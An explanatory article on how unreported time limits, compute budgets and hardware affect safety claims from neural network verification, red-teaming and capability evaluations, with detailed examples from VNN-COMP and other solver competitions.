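# Timeouts, compute budgets and hardware as hidden parameters in AI safety claims

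## What does a safety claim leave out when it omits its budget?

Much of the evidence that an AI system is safe comes from searches that found no *violation*. A violation can be an input that makes a neural network break a stated rule, an attack that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, or a dangerous task that a model manages to complete. Safety claims often give the result of a search without its *budget*, meaning everything that limits the search, including the time limit, the computer and the number of attempts.

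Suppose three reports each contain the sentence "no violation was found". In the first, a solver, a program that settles logical questions, checked every case that the property covers. No violation exists in those cases, and a longer run would not change that. In the second, the operators stopped the same solver after five minutes. It might have found a counterexample a second later, or needed another century to prove that none exists. In the third, a red team, a group of people paid to attack the system, made 200 attempts to get past a safeguard, and all of them failed. Statistics can put a limit on how often further attempts of the same kind would succeed, but the limit is not zero. For example, a weakness that lets through one attempt in 500 would go unnoticed in 200 independent attempts about two times in three.

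### The tests behind the claims

*Formal verification* proves mathematically, mostly using software, that a system has a property for every input in a stated set. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the yearly contest between programs that do this for neural networks. A typical problem consists of an image classifier, one input image, a threshold for how far the image may change, and a time limit. The verifier has to show that no change within the threshold alters the classification, or produce one that does. The time limit is as much a part of the problem's definition as the network and the property.

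The 200 attempts were an example of *red-teaming*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The target is often a *safeguard*, a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

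A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, if someone wanted it to. Models under test often work as *AI agents*, which use tools and act over many steps with little human oversight. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is its *scaffold*, and one attempt at a task is a *trajectory*. Evaluators also work on *elicitation*, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does a good deal of this testing, presents elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and the budget is one of those conditions.

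### Proved, refuted or undecided

A search for violations has three possible outcomes. *Proved* means no violation exists in the cases under study. *Refuted* means the search found a *witness*, a concrete violation that anyone can check, such as an input that breaks the property. *Undecided* means the search stopped before reaching either result.

Solvers print the distinction in their output. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard language for a large family of them, defines three results: "sat" if the solver has found a solution, "unsat" if it has established that there is none, and "unknown" if the search was inconclusive. Verifiers give the solver a description of a violation, so "sat" means that it found a violation and "unsat" means that it proved there is none. An "unknown" may mean that the solver reached a resource limit, or that its method is incomplete and so cannot settle every problem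 of that class. *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for the solver cvc5, describes a command that reports the cause. The cause matters because more time may settle a problem that hit a time limit but may not help with one that the method cannot handle.

The organisers of the neural network competition take the third outcome seriously in their scoring. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided problem earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that answered "proved" whenever its time ran out would gain points only if it were right more than 15 times in 16, assuming that a rival tool exposed each mistake.

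Red teams and capability evaluators can almost never prove that a system is safe, because nobody can list every prompt or every plan of action. When their search finds no violation, they have a *null result*, which doesn't prove that none exists. A solver that runs out of time after five minutes is in the same position, but by convention it prints "unknown". Red teams have no such convention, and a reader can easily mistake their null result for a proof.

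### A witness outlasts its budget

A witness, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard, proves that the safeguard can fail, whether the red team needed three attempts or thirty thousand to find it. The number of attempts still matters for judging how likely a real attacker is to find the prompt. Checking a witness also tends to take much less work than finding one. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020), a trial of programs that look for errors in software, followed competition rules that allowed two hours to confirm a proof and 12 minutes to confirm a violation. When tools disagree in the neural network competition, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and run the network on the input it supplies. Ladner and colleagues note that an input extremely close to the boundary can count as a violation or not depending on how the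 software rounds its numbers, so the organisers fix the software versions for the check.

A proof remains valid as long as its assumptions hold, but a null result applies only to the budget used to obtain it. A reader who does not know that budget cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

The best-known statement of this asymmetry is by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that testing is an effective way "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". People usually quote the line without the calculation it follows from, which is about a budget. Dijkstra's university had a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications. At 2<sup>14</sup> per second, trying them all would take 2<sup>40</sup> seconds, or roughly 30,000 years.

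Hardware has since changed that figure. At a billion multiplications per second, the same test takes about 208 days, and a thousand processors working at that speed would finish in about five hours. That would show the absence of errors by testing alone. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on Dijkstra's line, observes that this is possible whenever the set of inputs is finite and the tests cover all of it. For 64-bit numbers, a common size today, the same thousand processors would need about ten billion billion years. So "never" meant "not within any realistic budget", and for most systems that still holds. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the machine's internal structure, as formal verification does, instead of treating it as a black box, so that a few cases could stand for all the others.

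### Which way a short search errs

Cutting a search short tends to reduce the number of violations it finds. What that does to the published figure depends on the field.

A small budget lowers the attack success rate in red-teaming, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, and lowers the model's score in a capability evaluation, which makes the model look weaker than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as only a lower bound, and gives the example of a simulated network attack that no tested model completed on a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

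Both errors make a system look safer than it is. A developer might argue that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack and would refuse to try anyway. A short capability test makes the inability look more certain, and a short red-teaming exercise does the same for the refusal.

In formal verification, a short time limit leaves more problems undecided, so the count of proved properties comes out too low, which errs on the side of caution. The result overstates safety only if someone counts the undecided problems as safe because the verifier found no counterexample.

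### Five minutes on which machine?

Budgets come in many units, and each leaves something open.

| Unit | What it limits | What a reader still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long a person waits for the answer | The machine, and what else it was doing |
| Processor time | The work that processors do on the task | The type of processor, and any work on graphics chips |
| Memory | How much the search can hold at once | How long the search ran |
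| Tokens | The text that a model reads and writes | Whether the count includes input and hidden reasoning |
| Turns | The steps an agent takes, or the exchanges in a conversation | How much happens in each turn |
| Attempts | Separate tries at the same target | The length of each try, and how much the tries differ |
| Money | Total spending | Prices at the time |
| Staff hours | Human work | The skill of the staff, and their tools |

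Units of time are the easiest to confuse. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) asks researchers to state whether they measured wall-clock or processor time. Total processor time is hard to measure on machines with many processors, so researchers usually report wall-clock time together with the hardware. Without the hardware, the number of minutes means little. The neural network competition lets each team choose among three rented computers of equal cost, with 8, 32 and 64 virtual processors. Five minutes is 40 processor-minutes on the first, 160 on the second and 320 on the third. Their memory ranges from 61 to 256 gigabytes, and the computer with 64 processors has no graphics chip, which many verifiers use for their heaviest calculations.

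Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured how much hardware can affect a solver's results. They ran the same solvers on 200 SAT problems, using a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, with a limit of 900 seconds on both. In a SAT problem, the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula or show that none exist. MapleSat19 settled 77 problems on the old computer and 195 on the new one, so the number left undecided fell from 123 to 5. CaDiCaL went from 98 to 190 and Glucose from 106 to 188. The gain depends on the solver, so no fixed factor converts results from one machine to the other. Grasp, a solver from 1996, went only from 73 to 76.

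Tests of AI agents have the same difficulty with other units. McFadyen and colleagues wanted to compare their own budgets with those in published evaluations, which set limits in output tokens, turns or wall-clock time. Two of the benchmarks had no token limit, so the researchers estimated one from their own trajectories by counting the tokens that models had used before the published time or turn limit would have stopped them. The estimate depends on which models produced the trajectories, because a model that writes more per turn would give a higher figure for the same limit.

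### Runs that the budget cuts off

A run that reaches its limit without an answer is a *censored run*, a term from survival analysis. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) explains that stopping a run at a cap shows only that the cap is a lower bound on the time the run needed. If *T* is the time to success and *C* is the cut-off, the record contains min(*T*, *C*) and whether the run finished. The record of a censored run cannot rule out that *T* is infinite.

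Suppose a solver has 300 seconds for each of five problems. It finishes four of them, in 20, 45, 110 and 240 seconds, and runs out of time on the fifth. The mean time is 104 seconds if the fifth problem is left out and 143 if it is entered as 300 seconds. If the problem really needs 3,000 seconds, the true mean is 683. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) notes that both shortcuts systematically underestimate the running time. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* adds that most earlier work on predicting running times treated runs that were cut off as if they had finished at the limit. Even without knowing the fifth time, we can say that the solver finished four of the five problems within 300 seconds and that the median time is 110 seconds, because the median depends only on the fifth run being longer than the middle one.

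The same bookkeeping works for AI agents, and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies it to the number of steps an agent needs for a task. However, only some failed trajectories are censored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a trajectory as censored if it reached a step limit that the evaluators fixed in advance, since such a limit does not depend on how the agent was doing. The paper separates these cases from trajectories that ended because the software could not read the model's output, since that failure is information about the model.

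*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) has examples of both censored and uncensored failure. It tested whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, scalable artifacts, on a budget of 5 million tokens per run. In 21 of the 60 runs, the budget ran out before the agent declared its work complete. When the researchers removed the cut-off, some agents improved substantially, but the overall gap to what the underlying models could do directly did not close. One agent, by contrast, used only about one per cent of its tokens before declaring itself finished with 49 answers, an incomplete set, so a larger budget would not have helped it.

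## What does a neural network verifier know when its time runs out?

A neural network verifier that runs out of time has usually proved a good deal, though not the property its user asked about. What it has proved depends on how it divides up the problem, and a network with two neurons is enough to illustrate this.

### A property checked by hand

Most verification problems in this field, like the competition's image-classifier problems, concern *local robustness*. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition. A network is robust at an input *x* within a distance ε if it assigns the same label to every input *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε. This distance is the largest change in any single input value, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε at once.

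Many networks consist of *ReLU neurons*. Each one computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs max(0, *z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose a network takes one number *x* and has two such neurons, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). It computes a margin *m* = 1.5 − *a* − *b* and answers "cat" if *m* is positive and "dog" otherwise. At *x* = 0 the margin is 1.5, so the answer is "cat". Is the network robust within a distance of 1 around *x* = 0?

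A quick check bounds each neuron separately. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this lower bound is negative, the check can't rule out "dog". The bound is too pessimistic. It assumes *a* and *b* can both equal 1, but *a* equals 1 only when *x* is 1, and *b* equals 1 only when *x* is −1.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If *x* is zero or more, then *b* = 0 and *m* = 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. If *x* is zero or less, then *a* = 0 and *m* = 1.5 + *x*, which is also at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the property holds. At a distance of 2, the same split gives an exact lower bound of −0.5. The input *x* = 2 has that margin and the label "dog", so it is a witness.

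### Branch and bound

Verifiers do the same thing on a large scale, using a method called *branch and bound*. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, describe how it works for ReLU networks:

1. The verifier computes a rough lower bound on the margin over all the allowed inputs. If the bound is positive, the property holds. Many tools also try a quick attack at this stage, and a successful one ends the run with a witness.
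2. If the question is still open, the verifier picks an *unstable* neuron, one whose sum can be positive for some allowed inputs and negative for others. It splits the problem into those two cases. Within each case the neuron behaves like a simple linear function, so the bounds become tighter.
3. The verifier bounds the margin in each case and sets aside every case with a positive lower bound.
4. It repeats the last two steps on the remaining cases until none are left, a witness turns up or time runs out.

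Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, only linear problems remain, which a standard solver can solve exactly. Such a verifier is called *complete* because it would settle every question of its class if it had unlimited time and memory.

Rough bounds can produce false counterexamples, so Neurify, the verifier introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), runs the real network on each candidate before reporting it.

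### Why the number of cases can double

Splitting on an unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so *n* unstable neurons can give 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which could give up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

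In practice the search was far smaller. Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the networks with about 1.5 million splits in total. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often fixed the behaviour of all the others.

The worst case is still an obstacle. Katz and colleagues published a proof that deciding whether a violation exists is *NP-complete*. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer. Checking a proposed violation takes only one run of the network. But every known method for deciding whether one exists can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so no fixed time limit is long enough for all networks.

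Whether a problem times out also depends on the tool. One ACAS Xu property is that a certain network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reports that Reluplex had no answer for this property after 86,400 seconds (one day), while the paper's own verifier, ReluVal, finished in 9,240 seconds. Neurify later took 564 seconds. Some of ReluVal's gain may come from hardware, because it spread its work over a server with 16 processor cores.

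Even the choice of which neuron to split next affects how many problems a verifier solves. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) improved that choice in two existing verifiers, which then solved up to 57% more problems.

### What is left at the time limit

When time runs out, the verifier has a list of cases it has proved, a list of cases still open, and a lower bound on the margin across all of them. If the bound is −0.02, the verifier has proved that no allowed change pushes the margin below −0.02, but it has not proved that the label stays the same.

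The share of cases a verifier has proved does not measure the share of inputs proved safe or the share of work done. Cases differ in size, so when 99 of 100 are proved, the last one may still contain most of the inputs. It may also need a million more splits.

The record is more useful when the verifier splits the input itself. In one ACAS Xu test, ReluVal varied only the distance to the other aircraft, from 400 to 10,000. It divided this range into 262,144 parts and proved 163,915 of them safe. All the violations lay above 6,402, so the lower 63% of the range was safe. A verdict of "refuted" would have omitted both this and how common the violations are. For another ACAS Xu network, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counted at least 23,547 violating inputs on a grid with three decimal places, whereas an ordinary verifier returns one.

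*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that saves its unresolved cases at the time limit and starts from them when it meets a related problem. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused information from earlier solutions to solve problems that a fresh start could not solve within the same time limit. The time limit on such a run understates its real budget, which also includes the earlier runs.

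Most tools discard all this and print "unknown". The user asked a yes-or-no question, and another tool could rarely use the leftover cases because they depend on how the first tool split the problem. The neural network verification competition gives no reason to keep them either, since Ladner and colleagues give no credit for coming close.

A one-word inconclusive verdict also doesn't show why the run failed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on neural network code with a 900-second limit. More than half of the inconclusive results came from runs that hit the time limit, but almost a third arrived within the first few seconds, which suggests that many tools reject problems they cannot handle.

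### Three ways to count a timeout

Undecided problems complicate reporting when someone wants a single figure for a whole network. Suppose a classifier labels all 100 test images correctly, and a verifier then proves it robust at 62, finds counterexamples at 9 and times out on 29. The classifier's *robust accuracy*, the share of images at which it is both correct and robust, is then between 62% and 91%. The lower bound is called the *verified accuracy*, and the upper bound, the share of images on which no search has found a violation, is called the *attacked accuracy*.

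Anyone who reports a single percentage of safe results has to choose how to count the 29 timeouts. Counting them as unsafe gives 62%, counting them as safe gives 91%, and leaving them out gives 87% (62 of 71). The table shows the same calculation for three networks that read handwritten digits and one that steers a car, using Neurify's results with a one-hour limit. Its percentages are shares of properties, not images, because the researchers tested some images at several distances.

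| Network | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Counted as unsafe | Dropped | Counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 62 | 9 | 29 | 62.0% | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Digits, 100 neurons | 271 | 194 | 35 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 61.2% |
| Digits, 1,024 neurons | 322 | 41 | 137 | 64.4% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Digits, 4,804 neurons | 91 | 476 | 233 | 11.4% | 16.0% | 40.5% |
| Car steering, 10,276 neurons | 80 | 82 | 58 | 36.4% | 49.4% | 62.7% |

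Dropping the timeouts assumes that the undecided problems resemble the decided ones. Neurify's results on the digit network with 4,804 neurons suggest they don't. Out of 100 images, it timed out on none at a distance of 1, 12 at 5, 90 at 10, 80 at 15 and 45 at 25. The paper's explanation, given for similar networks, is that proofs are easy at small distances and counterexamples are common at large ones. The timeouts are concentrated in between, where the answer is least obvious, so a figure that excludes them describes the easier problems.

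Counting timeouts as unsafe is cautious, and common measures of robustness do this, but it favours networks that are easy to verify. A second network with a range of 70% to 75% would have a higher verified accuracy than the one in the example, yet it might be less robust. Some training methods are designed to make networks easier to verify, including the one used to train two of the networks that Kaulen and colleagues tested.

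Counting timeouts as safe treats a lack of time as evidence of safety. The resulting figure also depends on how hard someone attacked the network. ReluVal's developers ran a well-known attack on 40 ACAS Xu properties that they knew to be false, starting from randomly chosen inputs. The attack found violations of 6 properties with 10 starting points and 24 with 50. Judged by the attack alone, 34 of the 40 false properties would have looked safe with only 10 starting points.

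A better method narrows the range under the same time limit. At a distance of 5, Neurify timed out on 58 of 100 images without one of its two main techniques and on 12 with that technique, so the gap between the lower and upper figures fell from 58 points to 12.

### How much does more time help?

Researchers choose very different time limits. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) allowed two hours for most problems, on a single processor core with 20 gigabytes of memory. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu properties, so that all of them would fit into six hours.

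*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons of verifiers. The study ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier, and used about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics card (GPU) time. Every run had a limit of 3,600 seconds. Five of the verifiers ran on one processor core with 3 gigabytes of memory, and the other three each had a whole GPU.

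Renting the GPU machine would have cost about 47 times as much per hour, so König also compared the tools at equal cost, which cut the GPU tools' time limit to about 77 seconds. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table gives the number of problems solved on ReLU networks, out of 2,500 for each set. It covers the three GPU tools and the processor-based tool that solved the most problems on each set (VeriNet on MNIST and Neurify on CIFAR-10).

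| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST, 3,600 s | MNIST, 77 s | CIFAR-10, 3,600 s | CIFAR-10, 77 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | Processor | 1,799 | – | 841 | – |
| Neurify | Processor | 871 | – | 915 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 2,245 | 1,828 | 1,819 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 2,083 | 1,639 | 1,622 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 1,171 | 2,332 | 2,217 |

Together, the GPU tools solved 11,337 problems in the longer runs, and only 180 of those (1.6%) needed more than 77 seconds. For these tools and networks, raising the limit from 77 seconds to an hour therefore adds few solved problems. In the tests of general software verifiers with the 900-second limit, by contrast, correct answers arrived much more evenly over the whole period.

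Speed explains only part of the gap between processor and GPU tools. On CIFAR-10, the processor-based tools mostly failed because they could not handle the network's structure or returned an undefined error, which extra time does not fix. On MNIST networks with another type of neuron, called tanh, the processor-based VeriNet solved 556 of 600 problems, while α,β-CROWN solved only 319.

Memory can also be the limit. The verifier nnenum mostly failed on MNIST because it ran out of memory. When König raised its memory limit from 3 to 30 gigabytes, nnenum did not solve many more problems, but timed out instead.

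Running a second verifier can solve more problems than giving the first one more time. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 problems with 1,800 seconds each, while Neurify alone solved 915 with 3,600 seconds.

### Stopping runs that are unlikely to finish

If most answers come early, most of the later computing time goes into runs that will never produce one. Kaulen and colleagues tried to recognise and stop those runs. They recorded the progress of three verifiers on 11 sets of problems, with a limit of 600 seconds. Every 10 seconds, a statistical model predicted whether the run would finish in time. The model used facts about the problem, such as the number of unstable neurons, and partial results that verifiers normally discard, such as the number of open cases and the current bounds. If it predicted a timeout with more than 99% confidence, the method stopped the run and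 recorded "unknown".

In simulations on the researchers' recorded runs, this used 36% of the original computing time on average. Among the runs that lasted beyond the first check, the model correctly predicted 84% of the timeouts and wrongly predicted a timeout for 5% of the problems that the verifier would have solved. In the best case, α,β-CROWN's computing time on one set fell from 51.7 hours to 2.5, and the number of problems solved fell from 193 to 192. The worst loss was 10 problems out of 979. Lowering the required confidence to 50% saved more time, but the verifiers solved fewer problems. On one set, VeriNet then used 4% of its original time and solved 233 problems instead of 279.

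This saves money, but "unknown" no longer always means that the verifier needed more than its full 600 seconds. If a run was stopped after 20 seconds, "unknown" means only that a model predicted the run would time out. The statistical treatment of censored runs is also harder to justify, because the method stops the runs that are going badly.

A reader may not be able to tell whether a reported timeout was a run that reached its limit or one that was skipped. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives its verifier a limit of 1,800 seconds on most problems, but it skips any run estimated to take more than twice the limit and counts it as timed out. The paper states this rule in an appendix, and a reader who missed it would assume that every timeout was a run of at least half an hour.

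### "No bug up to depth *k*"

*Bounded model checking*, a method for finding errors in software and computer chips, puts the limit into the claim itself. It treats a system as a series of states and asks whether the system can reach a bad state within *k* steps. A program turns this question into one logical formula:

*I*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ∧ *T*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *s*<sub>*k*</sub>) ∧ (*B*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ∨ … ∨ *B*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>))

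Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". *I* describes the permitted starting states, *T* the permitted steps from one state to the next, and *B* the bad states. If a solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe a path to a bad state. If it proves that there are none, no bad state can be reached within *k* steps.

Suppose a controller fails when a counter reaches 12, and the counter starts at zero and can rise by at most one per step. A check to depth 10 finds no failure, but a check to depth 12 does. The first result is still correct, because it proves only that the controller cannot fail in its first 10 steps and does not show whether it can fail later.

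A result such as "no bug up to depth 20" means the same on any computer, though a faster machine may reach depth 40 in the time a slower one needs for depth 20. If the solver runs out of time at depth 21, the result for depth 20 still stands. Readers need to know what a step is, since 20 steps of a controller that acts ten times a second cover only two seconds. If someone can show that the system reaches all its possible states within some number of steps, a check to that depth rules out bugs at any depth. For large systems, that number is often too big to check or too hard to find.

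Neural network verifiers can similarly bound the safe distance around an input. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search that tries different values of this distance, ε, within a fixed time. A proof raises the largest distance known to be safe, and a counterexample lowers the smallest distance known to be unsafe. When time runs out, the user has a range instead of an "unknown". Katz and colleagues tested several distances around one ACAS Xu input and found that the network is robust up to 0.025 and that its label can change somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05.

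## What do solver competitions show about time limits?

Several yearly competitions run many solvers on the same problems under the same limits and publish the results. These results are some of the best public evidence of how a time limit affects which problems a solver can settle. They also show how much the outcome depends on the choice of limit and problems.

### How VNN-COMP sets its limits

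The neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) was held for the seventh time in 2026. Researchers and companies propose *benchmarks*, which are sets of related problems. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each problem in it, and these limits can total at most six hours. The organisers measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and don't count it against the limit.

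The six-hour cap forces proposers to choose between many problems and long runs. The text-classifier benchmark safeNLP has 1,080 problems with 20 seconds each, while a set of 45 traffic-sign problems allows up to 480 seconds each. Some limits are short by choice, such as the average of 30 seconds in the CORA benchmark, which is meant to encourage fast verification. The cap is not strict, since the limits in two of the 2026 benchmarks add up to 11.5 and 15 hours.

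### Solved and undecided problems in 2026

The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. The table gives its results on four benchmarks from the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues. The last column comes from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Problems | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Undecided in 2025 |
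|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (colour photographs) | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 | 71 |
| CORA (small images) | 180 | 30 s on average | 25 | 127 | 28 | 27 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 360 s on average | 27 | 11 | 22 | – |

Across the whole main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. About a third of those came from safeNLP, where it settled all 1,080, so the overall percentage depends as much on the sizes of the benchmarks as on the tool.

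The ACAS Xu benchmark is no longer a test of progress. When researchers first tried to verify its properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, within 116 seconds per instance.

On CIFAR-100, the number of undecided problems fell from 71 in 2025 to 40 in 2026. The two years probably used different images, because the competition has required randomly generated problems since 2022, so the drop may not be due to a better verifier. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, settled 112 of the CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 137 in 2026, but its total on a similar benchmark, TinyImageNet, fell from 153 to 136. Both years' reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code and the same type of computer. If the listing is right, the choice of images alone can change a result by about 20 problems in 200.

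### What the scoring rewards

The organisers rescale the points for each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's scores from all the benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore counts equally, whatever its size. One problem in the smallest benchmark, which has 12 problems, is worth about 8 points in the final ranking, while one safeNLP problem is worth less than 0.1.

A wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing is risky. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems in 2026 but scored zero on that benchmark because its 86 wrong answers lost it 12,900 points. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored about 89.

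VNN-COMP gives tools no extra credit for speed as long as they answer within the time limit. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that a tool therefore does best to keep trying until the limit. In practice, a user with thousands of properties to check would often do better to abandon hopeless runs early. Brix and colleagues suggest setting one time limit for a whole benchmark, which would reward tools that abandon such runs.

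Earlier rules rewarded speed. In 2021, the fastest tool on each problem received two extra points and the second fastest received one. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that four tools settled 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems that year. Of these four, nnenum came first on the benchmark with 1,910 points, while α,β-CROWN came sixth with 1,732, behind two tools that had settled fewer problems. Under the 2026 rules, the four tools that settled 185 would have tied for first.

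The penalty for a wrong answer works only if someone can show that it is wrong. The organisers can easily expose a false counterexample by running the network on it. They can detect a false "proved" only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

One benchmark, on a type of image classifier called a vision transformer, leaves little chance of catching a wrong "proved" answer. Its proposers used an attack with 1,000 starting points to remove almost every problem that had a counterexample, and they also removed the problems that a simple method could prove. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported "proved" on all 200 remaining problems, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. No tool found a counterexample. ACT may have proved properties that no other tool could, or some of its answers may be wrong, and the competition results don't show which. The proposers warn that the benchmark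 may not reveal such errors. Because scores are scaled so that the best tool gets 100, ACT's result also cut α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

Something similar happened in 2025, when a tool called NNV reported 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and α,β-CROWN settled 129. Once the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the boundary by up to a millionth, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

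### Who decides how hard the problems are

The proposers' choices largely determine what share of a benchmark goes unsolved. Brix and colleagues advise them to avoid problems that every tool can solve and sets in which no tool can solve anything. If proposers follow this advice, tools will always solve some of a benchmark's problems and fail on others, however good the tools become.

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how large the effect can be. Its proposer trained six image classifiers to be robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. The proposer then picked 10 properties per classifier:

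- two that had taken up to 10 seconds
- two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds
- three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that had timed out.

Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, six times their 5% share of the original runs. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 37% of the problems undecided. The 5% figure is the better guide to how often verification fails on these classifiers, while the benchmark is more useful for comparing verifiers on hard cases.

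CIFAR-100 has a similar filter, which removes the images that a basic method can verify. The 80% that α,β-CROWN settled is therefore a share of the harder images, and it would settle a higher share of ordinary ones.

Other benchmarks contain many easy problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries one kind of attack, then computes rough bounds, and stops if neither works. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran without a graphics chip. It still settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems, though it also gave 14 wrong answers. A long time limit therefore makes little difference for nearly half of the competition's problems.

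Difficulty can also depend on how the network is written. The Relusplitter benchmark takes old problems and rewrites each network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons, which force a verifier to split cases. Its proposers allow three times as long for the rewritten versions. A timeout on one of these gives some information about how the network is built but nothing new about its behaviour, which is identical to the original's.

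### Other competitions use other clocks

Three older competitions cover other kinds of solver. The SAT Competition tests SAT solvers, SMT-COMP tests solvers that use the SMT-LIB language, and SV-COMP tests tools that look for errors in software. Their organisers set one time limit for all the problems in a track, so people who propose problems do not control it. The table gives the usual rules of their main tracks in recent years.

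| Competition | Limit per problem | How it ranks tools | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP | Set by the proposer | Points, rescaled for each benchmark | Lose 150 points, against 10 for a correct answer |
| SAT Competition | 5,000 s | Average time, with a penalty for unsolved problems | Disqualify the solver |
| SMT-COMP | 20 minutes of wall-clock time | Number solved, with a separate ranking at 24 s | Count before anything else in the ranking |
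| SV-COMP | 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory | 2 points for a proof, 1 for a counterexample | Lose 32 points for a false proof, 16 for a false alarm |

SV-COMP's 15-minute limit applies to processor time, so a tool that keeps four cores busy reaches it in less than four minutes of elapsed time. SV-COMP penalises a false proof twice as heavily as a false alarm, whereas VNN-COMP penalises both equally.

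The SAT Competition scores solvers by their average runtime, counting each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds, which is twice the time limit. This score is called PAR-2, short for *penalised average runtime*. The factor of two is a convention, and choosing a different factor can change which solver wins.

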